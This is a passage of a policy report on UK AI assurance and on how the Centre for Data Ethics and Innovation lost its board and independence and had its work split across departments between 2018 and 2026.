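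This is partly right, since an employer is liable for discrimination whether or not anyone has audited its software. But a general duty not to discriminate does not tell the employer what to check, and judging by the 44% figure, many companies do not know. The binding requirements had also not given the government's own testers any legal power over developers by late 2026. The AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models for the government, still could not make companies hand over those models and relied on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

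### Assessors without agreed standards

The DRCF, the joint forum of the UK's digital regulators, interviewed assurance providers and found that their services ranged from light-touch advice to a check of a system's whole life cycle. Buyers may struggle to compare them. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could lead to harm.

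DSIT accepts the point and gives it as the reason for not certifying processes yet. In the meantime, it plans to keep supporting work on standards and to build up assessors' skills. This is sensible, but qualifying auditors does not ensure that they use the same methods. Two qualified auditors could still measure bias in the same CV software with different formulas and reach opposite conclusions.

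### Clients who choose their own auditors

The vendor of the CV software will often commission the assessment, so it can choose the assessor and switch to another next time if it dislikes the result. The CDEI acknowledged that even mature assurance systems fail, citing the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists raised a similar objection in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), complaining that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have selected.

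The British government's response is the voluntary code of ethics, and a professional register may follow. A register could at least put a dishonest auditor's livelihood at risk, which a voluntary code cannot, but neither would change who pays the auditor.

If the employer paid instead, the assessor would have less reason to please the vendor but would still need its cooperation. Depending on the service, an assessor may need anything from a few documents to full access to the model and its training data, and vendors often refuse on grounds of commercial secrecy. DSIT has pointed to one technical solution, a secure environment that the AI Security Institute piloted with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, where outsiders can evaluate a model without its owner revealing confidential information. Otherwise, DSIT is waiting for the consortium to establish what assessors need to see before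 it draws up guidelines on sharing information and considers how to get companies to follow them.

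## Why did the Centre never become independent, and where did its work go?

In 2018 ministers planned to make the Centre more permanent by putting it on a statutory footing after a trial period inside DCMS. The Centre went on to write the first assurance roadmap, but it no longer existed by the time DSIT published its own in 2025.

### What a statute would have changed

With an Act in place, a minister would normally have had to go back to Parliament to close the Centre or change its role. The legislation could also have settled questions the government had left open, such as whether the Centre should answer to the Secretary of State or to Parliament, and whether its money should keep coming through DCMS. Roger Taylor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2019 that the plan was to legislate "at the earliest possible opportunity", which he hoped would mean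 early 2020.

Darren Jones, a Labour member of the committee, had tried and failed to put the Centre on a statutory footing through the Data Protection Bill. He had also wanted it in the Cabinet Office, where it could oversee every department. He asked Taylor what the Centre could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to let it look at something. Taylor said it had no power except to say publicly what had happened.

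The Centre's lack of power to demand information could have been a serious weakness. Jones described a review of one police force's predictive software in which the academics could draw no conclusions because the documents they received were so heavily redacted. The suppliers considered their algorithms commercially sensitive. Taylor's solution was to work with regulators such as the ICO, which could already demand information. He thought that if the Centre ever asked for powers of its own, the first should be a power to request information, but he did not want to ask until the Centre had shown that its model worked.

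Taylor said a statute was "absolutely the right thing to do" for an independent adviser, but he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the Centre could only advise and his board would say what it thought. Until there was a law, he said, the board's independence depended on how its members behaved. He was probably right about his own board, but a law matters most when a later minister loses interest or appoints a different board, and he could not promise anything about that.

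### Ministers change the job first

No bill appeared in early 2020. That July, an MP asked whether it was government policy to make the Centre an independent, statutory body. John Whittingdale, a DCMS minister, did not answer yes or no. He replied that the government was considering the Centre's future functions, and that this would inform decisions on its status.

The order of those two decisions mattered a great deal. A body that criticises the government needs some protection from it. Once ministers had decided that the Centre would carry out government policy instead, which requires no such protection, they had little reason to legislate.

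They made the choice through the National Data Strategy, the government's September 2020 plan for getting more economic and public benefit from data. The consultation on the strategy also covered the Centre's functions and legal status. In the UK government's *Letter from Secretary of State to Roger Taylor* (July 2021), Oliver Dowden thanked Taylor for helping to define the Centre's future role. The themes of the year's work were data sharing, responsible innovation in the public sector, and AI assurance.

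Whittingdale announced on 10 September 2021 that the UK Government now wanted the Centre to concentrate on "operationalising government's data and AI policy". This meant working with organisations to test ways of governing data and AI, and removing whatever stopped them from innovating responsibly. The Centre was already running pilots in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care.

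Whittingdale said the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" for this role, and that the government was not planning a statutory footing "at this time". He also ended the requirement for the Centre to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, which withdrew the 2018 promise of an annual report. MPs could still scrutinise the Centre as they would any other part of the department, but they would have to take the initiative. Whittingdale said he had listened to the public's views in the consultation, but he did not tell Parliament what respondents thought about a statutory footing.

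Taylor left, and DCMS appointed a new board. Edwina Dunn, a member of the first board, became interim chair while the department looked for a permanent chair.

When an MP later asked how well the Centre's governance worked, DCMS called the arrangement "effective" for its current remit, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. DCMS added that the Centre was helping the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for AI and working with the government's self-driving vehicles unit on future regulation. This was useful work for specialists, but it was done jointly with willing departments, so it is poor evidence of whether the Centre could still give advice that a department did not want.

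### The board closes

The second board closed on 9 September 2023, almost exactly two years after Whittingdale had announced it. DSIT did not publicly announce the closure at the time. Officials thanked the members in the Centre's blog post of 26 September, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), and wrote that their terms "have now ended". In the same post, Marion Oswald, one of the members, called the closure "the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

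Two members gave a less friendly account in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, published by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the board's interim chair, said there had been "no conversation with me" beforehand. He also said he had "strong suspicions" about the decision, but did not explain them publicly. In the official blog post he warmly praised the Centre's staff, so his complaint was probably with the department. The other member, who remained anonymous, had assumed the board would continue. Around August, the members learned at short notice that the government would instead consult individual experts from a pool when a project needed them.

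These accounts are compatible. The appointments were for a fixed term and the dates fit, so "sacks" in the headline is too strong. But the end of a term explains only when the members left, not why DSIT, unlike DCMS in 2021, did not reappoint or replace them. DSIT told The Record that it was now drawing on a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure", including former members.

The board's eight members went through the standard public appointments process, met as a group and kept minutes. A pool of experts may well contain more expertise, but officials decide which expert to call and what to ask. An expert on hiring software who advises on one project has no obvious opportunity to say that the whole programme is short of staff.

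According to the minutes of the board's last meeting, on 5 September 2023, members worried that algorithmic transparency would lose momentum because the government had called on the Centre's staff to help prepare for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. They also thought the word "safety" was ambiguous, since the government was using it for the summit to mean long-term risks from the most advanced AI. They told Whittingdale, who attended part of the meeting, that they were concerned about how the department would support the Centre's work amid its competing priorities on AI.

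The main competitor was the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up to study those advanced systems and which later became the AI Security Institute. It had a budget of £100 million, more than twenty times what the Centre had in 2021/22. The anonymous board member contrasted the Taskforce's focus on longer-term national security with the Centre's work on tools organisations were already using.

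But ministers had probably lost interest before the taskforce appeared. A former senior official at the Centre told The Record that the early assumption was that it would get a statutory footing or become an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. By the time the Centre was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the official said, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". This is one insider's recollection, but it fits the sequence of events. The official also said that the Office for AI was struggling to get ministers' attention, which suggests that the problem was not limited to the Centre.

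### A new department, a new name and a split

The Centre had moved from DCMS to DSIT earlier in 2023. DSIT was created that February, but according to Murray, the Centre was still part of DCMS at the end of March. The move changed which secretary of state the Centre answered to but not its legal position, since it had never been separate from a department.

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). The new name was meant to "more accurately reflect its mission", according to the UK government's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024). The mission was to develop tools that help companies and public bodies adopt AI responsibly, in support of DSIT's aim of economic growth. The new name dropped both "ethics" and "innovation", the two words whose order peers had argued about in 2018.

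Murray told Parliament in October 2025 that the Centre's remit did not change when it was renamed, although its functions had evolved since 2018. This is believable because ministers had made the important change in 2021.

The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. In January 2025 DSIT divided its work and staff among three teams, as officials explained in the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025):

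- **The Government Digital Service (GDS)**, which modernises government and public services, took the work on responsible use of AI in the public sector. This included algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data while revealing less about the people in it.
- **The AI Opportunities Unit**, which was new, took AI assurance and the Manchester Prize, a £1 million annual award that the Centre had helped to design.
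- **The Digital Inclusion team** took the researchers who studied public attitudes.

DSIT wanted to place specialists "close to work to drive adoption of AI and digital technologies". It also said GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which might restore some of the outside advice lost with the board, at least for the public sector.

Nine months later, Murray gave Parliament two different accounts of what GDS had taken over from the unit. On 20 October 2025 Murray listed GDS among the teams in which the unit's main areas of work were now embedded. The next day, asked about staff numbers, Murray said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of GDS, and that DSIT had integrated the unit's functions into "other DSIT policy teams".

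The first answer is more likely to be right, because it matches what the unit announced in January. The second may be only technically correct. The question asked how many people in GDS did equivalent work, and DSIT may have had no separate group to count if it had mixed the unit's staff with the data ethics team already there. But the answer left MPs unable to find out how many people were still doing the Centre's work.

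### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its responsibilities among other departments. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) still treated the future of GDS as undecided. The Cabinet Office announced the next day, in its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), that GDS would go to DCMS. The Cabinet Office would take AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute. The business department would take on science and innovation, and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

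The Cabinet Office did not mention AI assurance, algorithmic transparency or research on public attitudes, although DSIT had launched its assurance consortium only six weeks earlier. Chi Onwurah had questioned the Centre's lack of powers at its launch in 2018. Now a committee chair, she complained in August that ministers had not confirmed which teams were going where, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

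Three cabinet ministers gave more detail on the division of responsibilities in a letter of 8 September, which appears in the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that the business department would be responsible for AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while DCMS would be responsible for digital government, digital skills and oversight of the technology sector. The ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" had not yet been assigned to a department. Some staff did not yet know where they would work.

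None of this settles where the Centre's old work now sits, but the likeliest homes are these:

| Work | Team from January 2025 | Probable department since July 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | GDS | DCMS, which received GDS | The Cabinet Office now leads on AI in the public sector |
| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit | Business, which received AI growth | AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and oversight of the technology sector to DCMS |
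| Public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | DCMS, which received digital skills | The government has not clearly said where the researchers went |

If the table is right, two of the three are back in the department that founded the Centre. The confusion also affected much better-known subjects. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on DCMS, was still asking in October which minister was responsible for AI and copyright.

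### Was it a mistake to absorb the Centre?

DSIT argued for absorbing the Centre on the grounds that specialists do more good when they work beside decision-makers. A colleague in GDS can object to a badly designed algorithm while there is still time to change it, whereas an outside adviser may not hear of it until it is in use. The Centre's history gives this some support. Ministers never accepted its recommendation of a mandatory transparency duty, but its staff got a transparency standard written by working with the officials responsible. The assurance work also continued without a separate unit. After the split, DSIT published the second roadmap and announced the £11 million fund.

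Critics could reply that specialists inside a department usually have to object in private. In 2020 the Centre could tell ministers in a published report that public bodies should have to disclose their most important algorithms, and the government had promised to answer within six months. A civil servant in GDS can give the same advice, but the minister can ignore it without anyone outside knowing. The anonymous board member told The Record they were "surprised and disappointed" that the government had not promoted the transparency standard in its 2023 white paper on AI. A GDS official would probably not say that in public about the department's own policy.

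Both arguments have some force, but the break-up of DSIT has weakened the first. In January 2025 the three teams belonged to one department. They now probably belong to two or more, and the assurance specialists may no longer share a minister with the people who run the transparency standard. Separating AI policy from digital and data policy risks making good decisions harder, according to Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026). A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the government's overall strategy and could bring the teams together, but it works from the prime minister's office, so it cannot replace an outside adviser.

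If Parliament had given the Centre a board and a duty to report in statute, ministers would probably have needed Parliament's consent to remove either. Instead, they ended the separate reports with a written statement and let the board lapse without an announcement. Even with a statute, ministers could still have kept the Centre short of money or ignored its reports.
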